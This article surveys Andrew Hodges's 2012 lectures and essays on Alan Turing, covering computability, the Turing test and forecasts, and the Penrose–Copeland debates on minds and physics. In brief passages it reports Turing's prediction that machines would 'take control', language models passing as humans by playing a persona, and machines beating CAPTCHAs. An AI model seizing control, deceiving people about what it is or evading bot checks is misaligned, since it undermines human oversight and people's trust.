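# Andrew Hodges's 2012 Lectures and Writings on Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence

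## Who is Andrew Hodges, and what did he say and write about Turing in 2012?

Andrew Hodges is a British mathematician at the University of Oxford and the biographer of Alan Turing (1912–1954). Turing, also a mathematician, worked out the theory behind the modern computer, led the scientific side of Britain's attack on German naval codes in the Second World War, and in 1950 published one of the founding papers of artificial intelligence (AI). Hodges's biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, came out in 1983 and has stayed in print. According to the author notes in Cooper and Hodges's *The Once and Future Turing*, his main research is in fundamental physics, where he is a colleague of Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist and a prominent critic of the idea that a computer could reproduce the mind. In 2012 Hodges was a tutorial fellow in mathematics at Wadham College, Oxford, and, according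 to Scientific American's *Will Computers Ever Know Everything?*, its dean.

In a February 2012 lecture, whose transcript the University of Oxford publishes, Hodges described the two ways he learned about Turing. In 1971, as a mathematics student active in the London Gay Liberation Front, he heard from people who had known Turing that a court had convicted Turing in 1952 over an affair with a young man, and that Turing had accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. Hodges and fellow activists put the story into a pamphlet, which nobody noticed. In 1977 a BBC television series revealed the work of Bletchley Park, the secret wartime codebreaking centre, and Oxford mathematicians told him that Turing had been its most important figure. Turing had left no diaries and few records, so Hodges sought out Turing's surviving friends and colleagues.

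The resulting biography stops at Turing's death. In *Update to Alan Turing*, which he later added to his website, Hodges explains that he wrote as if watching events with little knowledge of what lay ahead, and that he made few references to the world after 1954. His comparisons of Turing's ideas with later machines are therefore mostly outside the biography's main text, and he had many occasions to make them in 2012.

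The Turing Year, 2012, was a worldwide programme of events for the centenary of Turing's birth in London on 23 June 1912. The mathematical logician Barry Cooper chaired the committee behind it. Events ranged from academic conferences to a playable imitation of a Turing machine on Google's home page, which MacKinnon (2012), in *Jailbreaking Thought*, counted among the most apt tributes.

### Turing machines, computability and the imitation game

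Turing's 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem", answered the German mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement is provable. To show that there is none, Turing first had to define "method" exactly, which he did by describing a person who calculates by following rules. According to Technology Review, he modelled the person's memory as a long tape of symbols, and the person's training as a set of rules that depend on the symbol in view and on an internal "state of mind". This description was exact enough that a machine could carry out the process.

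This imagined device is the Turing machine. At each step it reads the symbol on one square of the tape, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one square along and goes into its next state. Adding one to a number takes two rules. Suppose the number is three, written as three 1s, with 0 standing for an empty square, and the machine starts in state A on the first 1. In state A on a 1, it leaves the 1 unchanged, moves right and stays in state A. In state A on a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and halts. The machine therefore passes the three 1s and writes a fourth in the first empty square.

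The two rules can also be written on a tape, for instance as A1→1RA and A0→1RH, where R stands for "move right" and H for "halt". Turing proved that a single machine, the universal machine, can read any such list of rules, followed by the number to work on, and do whatever the machine described by the list would have done. Since the rules are symbols on the tape, a program can alter them like any other data. Changing one character, so that the second rule becomes A0→0RH, turns the adding machine into one that leaves every number unchanged.

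Hodges put the universal machine at the centre of Turing's achievement. In the opening of an essay for *Science*, which Man Without Qualities' blog post *Turing Test* (2012) reproduces, he wrote that the machine rests on one counter-intuitive idea, that "instructions are themselves a form of data". The large calculators of the 1930s had nothing like it. Hodges described Turing's 1945 design for an electronic computer, later known as the ACE, as a practical version of the universal machine, in which instructions could operate on instructions to produce new ones. He considered the principle that instructions are data more influential since Turing's death than even the wartime codebreaking.

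A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it. Ordinary computers are faster than Turing machines but can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't, however much time and memory they have. The standard example of a problem that neither can solve, which Technology Review also uses, is determining whether any given program will ever finish. If a program could always do this, someone could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the first to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program would then run forever if the first predicted that it would finish, and stop if the first predicted that it would not. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly when the first predicted that it would not, so the first program cannot exist. Like the universal machine, this argument relies on using a program as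 the input to a program.

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, came fourteen years later, in the 1950 paper. Robert French, whose article on the test appeared beside Hodges's in *Science*, describes a computer and a person in separate rooms, both connected by teletype to an interrogator who may ask either of them anything. The computer tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to show who is the real human. If the interrogator cannot tell which is which, the computer counts as intelligent.

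### The talks and writings in order of date

Hodges recalls on his website, in *My publications on Alan Turing*, that several journals invited him to write for the centenary. He also gave at least five public lectures, on both sides of the Atlantic. None of the titles mentions artificial intelligence. Where the content survives, his remarks on the subject are part of accounts of Turing's life, codebreaking or the theory of computation, and some are only a few sentences long.

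Hodges gave the earliest of the lectures, "Alan Turing: The One Who Became a Zero", on Tuesday 7 February at the Oxford University Museum of Natural History. BCS's *Alan Turing* (2012), a notice from the computing society, describes it as the university's third annual lecture for LGBT History Month, with an introduction by the Vice-Chancellor. It is one of the best preserved of the lectures, and the podcast page for Hodges's *Alan Turing: The One Who Became a Zero* (2012) has 55 minutes of audio and the transcript. Hodges told his listeners at the start that he would not be lecturing on mathematics. His theme was three hidden histories that met in Turing: the codebreaking, the true origin of the computer, and Turing's life as a gay man, which took up most of the hour. Even so, he spent several minutes on the universal machine and on Turing's wish to build what Turing called a brain. He also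 recommended Turing's 1950 paper for its many remarks about human life and feeling, which he found in almost no other computer writing of its time.

Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is reliable for the general argument but not for exact wording. At one point Turing's name appears as that of the footballer Alan Shearer. The transcript also garbles the name of Christopher Strachey, the colleague whose program composed love letters on the Manchester computer. It has Hodges saying that Turing was arrested sixty years ago "yesterday", but the arrest was on 7 February 1952, sixty years to the day before the lecture.

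*Nature* published a Turing special issue on 23 February. Gianchandani (2012), in *In This Week's Nature, "Alan Turing at 100"*, quotes its editorial, which credited Turing with founding both the digital age and artificial intelligence and proposed calling 2012 "The Year of Intelligence". Hodges contributed a comment on page 441 of volume 482. He lists it without a title and describes it only as "topical", so it is not firm evidence of his views on AI. According to Mind Hacks' *a fitting tribute to alan turing* (2012), Turing's biographer discussed the 1936 paper, the Enigma codes and machine intelligence on the journal's podcast. Mind Hacks does not name the biographer, but it was very probably Hodges. Hodges gave an interview to American public radio that year, and the audio is still online at To The Best Of Our Knowledge's *The Roots of Turing's Genius*.

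The most philosophical of the writings, Hodges's *Beyond Turing's Machines* (2012), appeared in *Science* on 13 April. It discusses what the theory of computation leaves open about minds and the physical world. Hodges's list gives its page number as 136, but a published abstract gives page 163 of volume 336, number 6078. The list is almost certainly wrong, since the abstract has the correct issue and date, and 136 is 163 with two digits swapped. Besides the abstract, the first two paragraphs are freely available, and Scientific American discussed the argument in the week of publication.

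Ten days later Hodges gave the Louis Clark Vanuxem Lecture, an event for the university and the public, at Princeton, where Turing had studied from 1936 to 1938. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Honoring Alan Turing* (2016), a 2012 notice that now carries a later web date, lists the lecture for 8 p.m. on 23 April in McCosh 50. A listing from CHSTM (2012), a consortium for the history of science, gives 1 a.m. on 24 April, which is the same time in Britain. According to the abstract in that listing, the lecture would survey Turing's life, focusing on the decisions he made in 1938. Hodges thought these decisions affected everything afterwards, including the outcome of the war, and foreshadowed Turing's later role as a "computer prophet". Only announcements of the lecture appear to survive.

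Princeton University Press reissued the biography in May with a centenary preface and the main text unchanged; Vintage published the British edition. James Sumner (2012), reviewing *Alan Turing*, noted that the previous preface, from 1992, had concentrated on newly discovered sources, whereas this one dealt mainly with the effects of the book's success. The new preface also has a passage on technology, from which MacKinnon quotes Hodges's claim that online search engines are equivalent to Turing machines, because they are algorithms, and that they descend from the algorithms Turing developed against Enigma.

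The preface in copies now on sale may not be the one Hodges wrote in 2012, so anyone quoting it should check the edition. A further edition replaced the centenary one in 2014. On the book's web page, *Alan Turing: the Enigma*, Hodges describes the 2014 preface as "updating" in one place and as the same as before in another. In his later *Update*, he counts the prefaces of 1992, 2012 and 2014 as three separate pieces. MacKinnon's quotations date from September 2012, so they can be attributed to that year.

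In June, Hodges (2012) published *Turing and the test of time*, a one-page opinion column in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main international body for electrical engineers. Its abstract describes the response to Turing's centenary as extraordinary and as reaching well beyond scientific circles. It calls Turing one of the seminal figures of the twentieth century, whose life people appreciate better in the twenty-first century than they did in his own time.

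The event with the strongest link to working computer scientists took place on 4 September in the auditorium of Berkeley City College in California. Two research institutes, the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) and the new Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, invited the public free of charge. Hodges lectured for an hour on the current understanding of Turing's life, work and early death. He then joined a panel on Turing's influence on present research in logic, computer science, complexity (the study of how much time and memory problems demand) and biology. MSRI's *Biographer Andrew Hodges and distinguished panelists discuss the enigma* (2012) names Richard Karp as moderator and lists the other speakers:

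- Martin Davis of the Courant Institute, a logician
- Donald Knuth of Stanford, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*
- Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of the standard textbook on AI
- Dana Scott of Carnegie Mellon, a logician and computer scientist
- Luca Trevisan of Stanford, a complexity theorist

The event page, MSRI's *Alan Turing: A Centenary Celebration* (2012), links to videos of both the lecture and the panel.

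Hodges's keynote for *ERCIM News*, *The Impact of Alan Turing* (Hodges, 2012), is the year's most useful statement in his own written words. It was published on 8 October in the magazine, which belongs to a European consortium of research institutes in computing and mathematics, and the full text is online. Its five paragraphs cover the public response to the centenary, the slow recognition of the universal machine, Turing's taste for practical engineering, his failure to publish more of his ideas, and the questions he left open, including the connection between logic and physics.

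One of Hodges's last two lectures of the year was "Alan Turing: Not Just a Beautiful Mind", which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, announced as a free public lecture in the history of science. The archived notice, Royal Society's *Alan Turing* (2012), gives the date as 17 November, a Saturday, but the month may be a slip for October, when the 17th fell on a Wednesday. According to the abstract, Hodges meant to correct the picture of Turing as purely a theorist. Few people, in his time or since, had appreciated how much effort Turing put into turning the universal machine into a working computer, partly because the link between the two lay in his secret work at Bletchley Park. As with the Princeton lecture, the announcement is the only record found.

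The last talk, *Alan Turing: The Power of Mathematical Discovery* (2012), is on video. A joint website of American mathematics institutes lists it under 4 December without naming a place. The link from Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Alan Turing* leads to an entry in the 2012–13 programme of the Institute for Mathematics and its Applications at the University of Minnesota, and the entry's code contains the same date. Minnesota was therefore the host, and 4 December was the date of the lecture, not the upload. Hodges spoke about Turing's mathematics. According to the abstract, Turing's influence on computers, the philosophy of mind and the war all came from his innovative mathematical work.

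## How did Hodges compare Turing's predictions with the computers and AI that followed?

Hodges thought Turing had been right about computers, and that people overlooked this because Turing's forecasts were mainly about software. Hodges was more reserved about machine intelligence. He explained Turing's forecast for the year 2000 several times, but mostly left others to judge whether it had come true.

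### One machine for every task

Turing expected one kind of machine to do any job, given the right program. In the February lecture, Hodges said that the expensive, difficult and isolated computers of the 1940s and 1950s were not what Turing had in mind. Hodges's examples of the jobs one machine can do, in the transcript from the University of Oxford, were photographs, CDs, text processing, climate modelling, chess and filing. He gave equal weight to the fact that people download software just as they download data, and that one piece of software can edit, modify or translate another. A machine that manipulates symbols by rules can do more than arithmetic, and according to the abstract of *Beyond Turing's Machines*, the universal machine put logic rather than arithmetic at the centre of computing.

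Turing carried this idea into the ACE, which he formally proposed to the National Physical Laboratory in London in March 1946. Hodges quotes the proposal in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing (published in 2002, updated in 2013). Turing called programs "instruction tables" and expected mathematicians with some talent for puzzles to write them. He thought they would have plenty to do, because every known process would need translating into that form. The work need never become drudgery, because the machine could take over any part that was "quite mechanical". Turing was describing a programming profession, and programs that help to write programs, before any such computer existed. In Hodges's view, the remarks "correctly described the future trajectory of the computer industry".

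The later history supports him. In 1951 Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster, wrote to Turing about a program that would write programs in more basic instructions. Hodges recounted in a 2016 lecture that Strachey used the word "utopian". Such programs, called compilers, were in ordinary use by the end of that decade; IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957. Language models that produce code from a request in English now do some of the work that Turing had reserved for the mathematicians.

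By Hodges's account, the industry arrived at the future Turing described without following his plan. In the ERCIM keynote, Hodges called the plan for software "the most powerful aspect" of the ACE design, but said it was "never really followed up". The laboratory finished only a cut-down version of the ACE, in 1950, which visitors can see at the Science Museum.

Hodges gave two different dates for when computers caught up with Turing. In February he chose the 1970s, when miniaturisation let people begin to use computers in "almost throwaway fashion" and software became the important part. In October, in the ERCIM keynote, he wrote that the universal machine had been vindicated "only recently", as general-purpose chips took over more and more functions. The dates are compatible if the 1970s began a process that was still going on in 2012, but they depend on different evidence. The earlier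 date is about computers becoming cheaper and more widely used, since compilers, which are software that works on other software, existed well before the 1970s. The later date is about programs on a phone replacing dedicated devices such as cameras, music players and satellite navigation units. Hodges used this example in June 2024 on SpyCast, the podcast of the International Spy Museum in Washington. He said that tapping an app switches the phone from one process to another without changing the hardware, which he called "the principle of the universal machine".

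His remark about chips has held up less well. Since 2012 AI developers have relied on processors that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections). They first used graphics chips, then chips that Google and others designed for the purpose. Companies choose these chips for speed and cost, and their use is a partial retreat from one type of chip for everything. It does not contradict Turing's theory of universality, which concerns what a machine can compute, because an ordinary processor with enough memory could run the same programs, only far more slowly.

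The centenary preface makes the bolder claim that online search engines descend from Turing's Enigma methods, which Hodges called "search engines for the keys to the Reich". MacKinnon introduces the passage as an account of Google's debt to Turing, though the quoted words do not name the company. Hodges also says that search engines are equivalent to Turing machines, but this is true of every program and not specific to search.

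The claim of descent is harder to support. Turing's codebreaking machine, the bombe, started from a guess at part of a message and eliminated the Enigma settings that contradicted it. A web search engine ranks pages by how well they answer a query. Both search a vast number of possibilities quickly, and Turing's wartime statistics, like a search engine's, combined many small pieces of evidence. But Hodges said in the 2016 lecture that Britain's signals intelligence agency had released Turing's paper on those statistics only in 2012, so the designers of the first search engines cannot have read it. Some of the ideas were published earlier, in a 1950 book by Turing's wartime assistant I. J. Good. "Descendants" is therefore best read as a claim of resemblance, with at most an indirect influence.

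### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing also made predictions about intelligence, some of them precise. In the ACE proposal he wrote that a computer could probably be made to play very good chess, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. His best-known prediction, in the 1950 paper, was that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He added that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

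Hodges did not assess how accurate this forecast was in either the February lecture or the ERCIM keynote. In the keynote he called the 1950 paper a classic and wrote that the questions that most excited Turing were still alive. He made more specific comments in other years.

Hodges was clearest about storage. Turing's figure of 10⁹ binary digits equals 125 megabytes, at eight binary digits to the byte. Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, a chapter he had submitted in 2002, wrote that modern personal computers far surpassed this figure. That was true of their hard disks, which already held several gigabytes. Their working memory was closer to Turing's figure, at 64 or 128 megabytes in a typical new machine in 2000. Bishop (2010), in *The Imitation Game*, also judged the storage forecast fairly accurate, but gave it as "1G", which would be eight times too high if it means a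 gigabyte.

Turing predicted that an interrogator would correctly identify the machine at most 70% of the time, which means that the machine would pass for the human in at least 30% of games. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, and no interrogator could expect to do better against a machine indistinguishable from a person. Turing's forecast therefore allowed for a machine that most interrogators could still identify.

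In the 2016 lecture Hodges called this a "cautious 50 year prophecy". The prediction was cautious in its terms, but it set too early a date. The businessman Hugh Loebner funded the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a separate entry from Hodges's own, programs in the contest had come nowhere near Turing's standard by the end of the century. Hodges wrote in his chapter that Turing's forecast had stimulated the contest as 2000 approached, but he did not assess the results.

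Hodges saw one of these contests at the University of Reading on 12 October 2008. Shah (2008), one of the organisers, listed him among the invited guests. He also spoke at a symposium held alongside it, which Andrew reported on in the journal *Kybernetes* (*AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, 2009). Hodges says in his list of publications that his participation led to a 2010 article in the same journal, "Fair play for machines".

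The title comes from a talk Turing gave in 1947. He argued that human mathematicians make mistakes, so it is unfair to demand that a machine be infallible before calling it intelligent. In the 2008 chapter, Hodges traced the imitation game to this argument. He read the game as primarily a way to hold machines and people to the same standard, which may be why he was more interested in its origin than in the scores.

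The Reading scores were close to Turing's mark. Each interrogator in the final had five minutes to question both the program and the person, or about two and a half minutes for the program. Bishop points out that it is unclear from Turing's wording whether he meant five minutes in total or five minutes for each. The best program, Elbot, deceived 25% of its interrogators. Shah reports 12 tests for each finalist, so Elbot deceived three people, and a fourth would have raised its score to 33%. With so few tests, the result could hardly distinguish a program that met Turing's criterion from one that fell a little short.

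Bishop, writing in November 2009, thought it very likely that a program would reach 30% within a few years. In 2014 the organisers of another event, at the Royal Society in London, announced that Eugene Goostman had deceived 33% of the judges. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Its success shows that a machine could reach 30% with limited abilities.

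Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a more demanding trial, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people took part, some students and the others paid volunteers recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. In some games, the researchers instructed the language models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s.

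| System | Interrogators who chose it as the human | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% | 79% |

The results in the first four rows all meet Turing's 70% criterion, but only the top two reach the 50% that a perfect imitation would produce. GPT-4.5 scored well above 50%, as interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual person. The 50% level applies to three-party tests because the interrogator has to choose between two partners, and a guess is right half the time. A test with one hidden partner has no such fixed level. An interrogator who tends to answer "human" will pass almost any program, so 30%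 means something different there. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* describes both versions, since the 2008 organisers used single partners in the preliminary round and pairs in the final.

By Turing's own criterion, the 2014 result came about 14 years later than he forecast. By the stricter standard that an interrogator can do no better than guess, success came about 25 years late. Both results involved ordinary people and short conversations. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing suggested that success in a harder version, with no questions barred, was at least a hundred years away.

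Turing expected computers to have 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he expected this to be enough to play the game well. Hodges did not examine the second part of this forecast, but the trial also bears on it. The Llama model in the trial contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion binary digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might do as well, but the programs that have convinced interrogators most reliably are far larger than he expected.

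Hodges never assessed whether Turing's prediction about language came true. In the Stanford entry he quoted it to show that Turing had offered his view of the mind as a hypothesis, "even a manifesto", rather than a detailed argument. Bishop doubted that success in a short test would change educated opinion, and he has been largely right. People now routinely talk about machines thinking, and AI companies use the word in product names, but anyone who means it literally can still expect to be contradicted.

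### Machines that learn

Hodges compares Turing's methods with later AI more readily than he checks the dates Turing predicted. In the Stanford entry he discusses a 1948 report in which Turing proposed networks of simple components that a teacher could train to do a task. Hodges accepts that Turing in this sense predicted neural networks, but notes that Turing's versions lacked the layers researchers introduced from the 1950s onwards. Turing also mentioned "genetical or evolutionary search", which Hodges connects with the genetic algorithms of the late 1980s, programs that improve solutions by variation and selection.

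In 1950 Turing recommended both writing explicit rules, as the designers of expert systems later did, and building a "child machine" and educating it. These two approaches later divided AI researchers. Hodges, who considered the question "still highly pertinent", stressed that Turing wanted to try both. Since then learning has done far better than hand-written rules in language and vision. The qualification about layers has also proved important, because today's leading systems are neural networks with many layers.

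Hodges insisted that a learning machine is still a computer carrying out a program, though people sometimes call such systems "nonalgorithmic" because nobody planned their behaviour in detail. Turing meant to simulate his networks on an ordinary digital computer and to program the teaching as well. He would let the system run for some time and then break in, like an "inspector of schools", to see what progress it had made. Developers now train language models in much the same way: an automatic procedure adjusts the network, and they test it at intervals.

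Hodges has said little about these newer systems. In the 2016 lecture he mentioned Turing's ideas about neural networks but no AI of the day, although some months earlier AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, had beaten one of the world's best Go players. In the 2024 interview the host brought up ChatGPT and imagined how excited Turing would have been. Hodges agreed, and called it "quite uncanny" that Turing had chosen text messages for his test, with jokes, subtleties and deception, when only a couple of computers were working in the world. He also said that machines can solve many of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. He praised Turing's foresight about how people would deal with computers, but did not say whether ChatGPT was intelligent or had passed the test.

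He also left out Turing's most alarming prediction. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Hodges did not mention this in the February lecture or the ERCIM keynote. It is also absent from the abstracts of his *Science* essay and *IEEE Spectrum* column, and from the 2008 chapter, the Stanford entry, the 2016 lecture and the 2024 interview.

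In both the chapter and the Stanford entry, Hodges did discuss a remark from a 1951 BBC talk. Turing conceded that a computer could imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, and that quantum mechanics might make such prediction impossible. Hodges thus covered Turing's doubt about whether machines could match the mind, but not what Turing expected to happen if they did.

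## Did Hodges think a computer could do everything a mind does?

In 2012 Hodges left the question open because he thought the answer depended on physics that nobody yet understood. In the Science essay he followed Turing from the limits of computing to the claim that a computer could reproduce the brain, and then to the doubt about quantum mechanics that Turing raised in 1951. In other writings he was much firmer that imaginary machines that outdo ordinary computers by being infinitely fast or exact have no bearing on the real world.

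### The argument of the Science essay

According to the abstract of *Beyond Turing's Machines*, Turing set out the limits of computing in 1936 and later suggested that the steps in mathematics that follow no rule, and so are not computable, could be identified with mental "intuition".

This idea comes from his 1938 doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His example is a statement about numbers which, once decoded, means "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false. So if the rules prove only truths, they cannot prove the statement, which makes it true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, although the rules cannot prove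 it.

Turing studied what happens when someone adds the unprovable statement to the rules as a new axiom, then repeats the process with the unprovable statement of each enlarged system. The work reached no definite conclusion. In his Stanford entry, Hodges notes that Turing at this time accepted "without criticism" that mathematicians can recognise such truths by intuition.

By 1945 Turing had changed his mind. Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, dates the change to about 1941, when Turing was watching mechanical methods overtake human guesswork and judgement at Bletchley Park. From then on, Turing believed that a mind carries out a computable process even when it follows no conscious rule. In 1948 he wrote about giving machines "initiative", which he hoped to produce by methods such as his trainable networks. Hodges sees this initiative as taking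 the place of intuition.

The central argument, from Turing's 1950 paper, is that a universal machine can do the work of any machine whose behaviour is computable, so if the brain's behaviour is computable, a computer with the right program can reproduce it. The conclusion follows, but the premise that the brain's behaviour is computable is a conjecture. Turing defended it against the objection that the brain is continuous, while a computer moves between separate states. He admitted that a tiny error about one nerve impulse might make a large difference later, so a simulation could not predict exactly what a particular brain would do. But he thought a digital machine that made some random choices could imitate the brain well enough.

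A year later, in his BBC talk, Turing mentioned the possible exception. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a "wave function", which changes in two ways. Between measurements, an equation fixes exactly how it develops. When someone makes a measurement, it "reduces" to one of several possible results, and the theory gives only their probabilities. Hodges concludes that Turing must have had reduction in mind, since only reduction is unpredictable.

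Turing attributed this doubt to the astronomer Arthur Eddington without committing himself to it. Hodges wrote in a paper based on a 2004 talk that Turing presented it "as almost fanciful". Scientific American therefore overstated Turing's view when it reported that he suspected quantum rules gave the brain some freedom from determinism. Turing returned to the subject in his last months, pointing out that, in standard quantum theory, observing a system more and more often makes it less and less likely to change, so continual observation would freeze it. Hodges thinks Turing was probably looking for a theory that made reduction predictable, which would have removed the exception and supported his case for a computable brain.

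Quantum computers, which researchers have developed since the 1980s, do not help settle the matter. They rely on the predictable part of quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate whatever they can. They may solve some problems far faster, but the Science essay is clear that they have not enlarged the range of problems a machine can solve.

The essay ends with a question, quoted in White's *Turing asked the most interesting questions in science* (2012): "Does computation with discrete symbols give a complete account of the physical world?" Hodges then asks how to make the connection clear if it does, and where computation fails if it does not. This question is broader than the one about minds. If all physical processes are computable and the brain is a physical system, then Turing's premise is true. If some are not computable, the premise could still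 be true, because the brain might not use those processes.

### Machines with unlimited speed or precision

Hodges first considers two kinds of proposal for going beyond the computable. One kind is imaginary machines with some unlimited power. The simplest is a Turing machine that keeps accelerating. If its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, it completes infinitely many steps in one second. It could tell whether any given program ever finishes by running the program for that second and checking whether it had stopped. Hodges calls this an infinite "if". Such a machine could do any computation in an arbitrarily short time, and nothing in known physics would allow it.

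Unlimited precision is a less obvious way to get the same result. Suppose someone numbers all possible programs and writes down a decimal whose digits answer the halting problem: 1 if the program with that number eventually stops, and 0 if it runs for ever. If programs 1 and 4 stop but 2 and 3 do not, the decimal begins 0.1001. The number is definite, but no program can print all its digits, because that program would solve the halting problem.

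Suppose a capacitor, which stores electric charge, holds exactly this amount of charge in some unit. To learn whether program 1,000 stops, an experimenter measures the charge and reads the thousandth digit. The apparatus seems to solve an uncomputable problem only because the charge contained the answers from the start. The proposal does not explain how they got there.

In *Machines and Oracles*, a page on his website, Hodges attacks a version of this device that appeared in *Scientific American* in April 1999. Charge comes in whole electrons, so counting it gives a whole number. If the experimenter treats the charge as a continuous quantity instead, it has no exact value to measure. Hodges compares this to asking for "the exact width of a cloud". No one could check that the digits were right, either.

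Very high precision would not be enough either. A computer program can store the first billion digits of any number, so some program could print the result of any measurement with finitely many digits. Only the infinitely many remaining digits make the number uncomputable, and in practice the later digits of a measurement are noise. Hodges says that gravitational waves from colliding neutrinos in a distant galaxy would wipe out all but the first few digits.

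Giving a computer random numbers, such as the results of coin tosses, doesn't solve the problem. An endless random sequence is almost certain to be uncomputable, but in Hodges's view access to a random number "gives no useful knowledge at all". Unlike the digits of the halting number, the results of coin tosses don't answer any questions.

### Penrose's proposal and the argument from Gödel's theorem

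The other kind of proposal concerns the laws of nature, and the essay's main example comes from Roger Penrose, Hodges's colleague at Oxford. Penrose starts from the claim that a mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. No computable procedure can recognise all such truths, so he concludes, as Gödel did, that human understanding is not a computation. But *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* explains that Penrose also holds that the mind depends entirely on the physical brain, so he infers that some physical law must itself be uncomputable. He thinks this law governs reduction, which would then only appear to be random.

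Penrose predicts a new theory of physics that would have to replace part of quantum mechanics, and he expects the brain to use it. Unlike the proposals for machines with unlimited powers, his does not involve building anything or storing infinite information in an object.

Turing had already answered the first step in 1947, when he asked for "fair play" for machines, meaning that they should be allowed to make mistakes as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem and Turing's results show that no machine can answer every mathematical question correctly, so a machine that must never be wrong will leave some unanswered. But a machine that is allowed to guess can answer them all, though sometimes wrongly, and the theorems don't limit how intelligent it could be.

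This reply defeats the claim that Gödel's theorem proves minds superior to machines, though it does not show that machines can equal minds. Penrose rejects the reply because he holds that mathematical truths exist independently of the people who discover them, which he thinks makes human error irrelevant. The logician Martin Davis sides with Turing.

The mathematician's reasoning that the unprovable statement is true works only if the rules prove nothing false. Most mathematicians are confident of this for the ordinary rules of arithmetic. But if a computable process underlies a mathematician's thinking, its rules would be enormously complicated, and the mathematician might have no way of knowing whether they were reliable. The weakest point of Penrose's argument is that it requires people to know this.

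Hodges does not say who is right. He reports in the Stanford entry that there is "widespread disagreement" about whether people see the truth of Gödel's statements. In the 2000 talk he acknowledged that "virtually the whole of the scientific world" supported Turing's assumptions, but he suspected that Turing was never fully sure of them. Turing was less confident about his reply based on mistakes in the 1951 broadcast than he had been the year before. In his last paper, from 1954, he wrote only that formal systems need interpreting with "common sense".

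Hodges is similarly reserved in the Science essay, where he sets out what Penrose's ideas would imply without endorsing them. He grants that they appear to contradict what Turing thought after 1945, but counts them as part of Turing's legacy because they bring logic and physics together. His sympathy for them is clearer in the earlier paper, which names Penrose's work as an example of what physicists may yet discover and dismisses the schemes with unlimited speed or storage as "rather trivial". In his October 2012 ERCIM keynote, Hodges again called the connection between logic and physics "a fundamental problem in modern scientific thought".

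### The dispute with Jack Copeland

Hodges had worked out his objections to infinite precision in a long argument with Jack Copeland, a philosopher in New Zealand who has edited Turing's writings. In their 1999 *Scientific American* article, Copeland and his colleague Diane Proudfoot presented the capacitor as a way to realise the "oracle", an idea from Turing's 1939 paper.

An oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers to some uncomputable problem, such as the halting problem. Turing described machines that take ordinary steps but can also query the oracle and use its answer. Logicians still use the idea to compare uncomputable problems, by asking which ones they could solve given the answers to another.

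Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), in *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, rely on Turing's description of these devices as "a new kind of machine". They call computing beyond the reach of a universal machine "hypercomputation", and credit Turing as the first to investigate it. They admit that building such a machine is "a big if", but say that the search for suitable physical, chemical or biological processes is beginning. Hodges relies on a different remark, in which Turing declines to say more about the oracle "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine".

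Both quotations are genuine, and they are consistent with each other. The "new kind of machine" is the whole arrangement, and the oracle is its non-mechanical part. Turing did imagine machines that solve uncomputable problems, as Copeland and Proudfoot say, but he did not suggest how anyone might build one. Hodges adds that Turing left oracles out when he classified machines in 1948 and never mentioned them in his post-war writing about minds.

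They also disagree about Turing's 1936 paper. In the biography, Hodges wrote that the universal machine could take over the work of "any machine". Copeland objected that Turing had shown this only for Turing machines, which model a person calculating by rule with pencil and paper, and so had set no limit on other kinds of machine. Copeland and Sylvan's *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine* gives an example of what another kind of machine might do. A Turing machine receives the digits of an uncomputable number one at a time from outside and doubles each of them. No Turing machine working alone could produce the same output. Hodges's objection to the capacitor applies here too, because the uncomputable part comes entirely from outside the machine, and the example leaves unexplained what could supply it.

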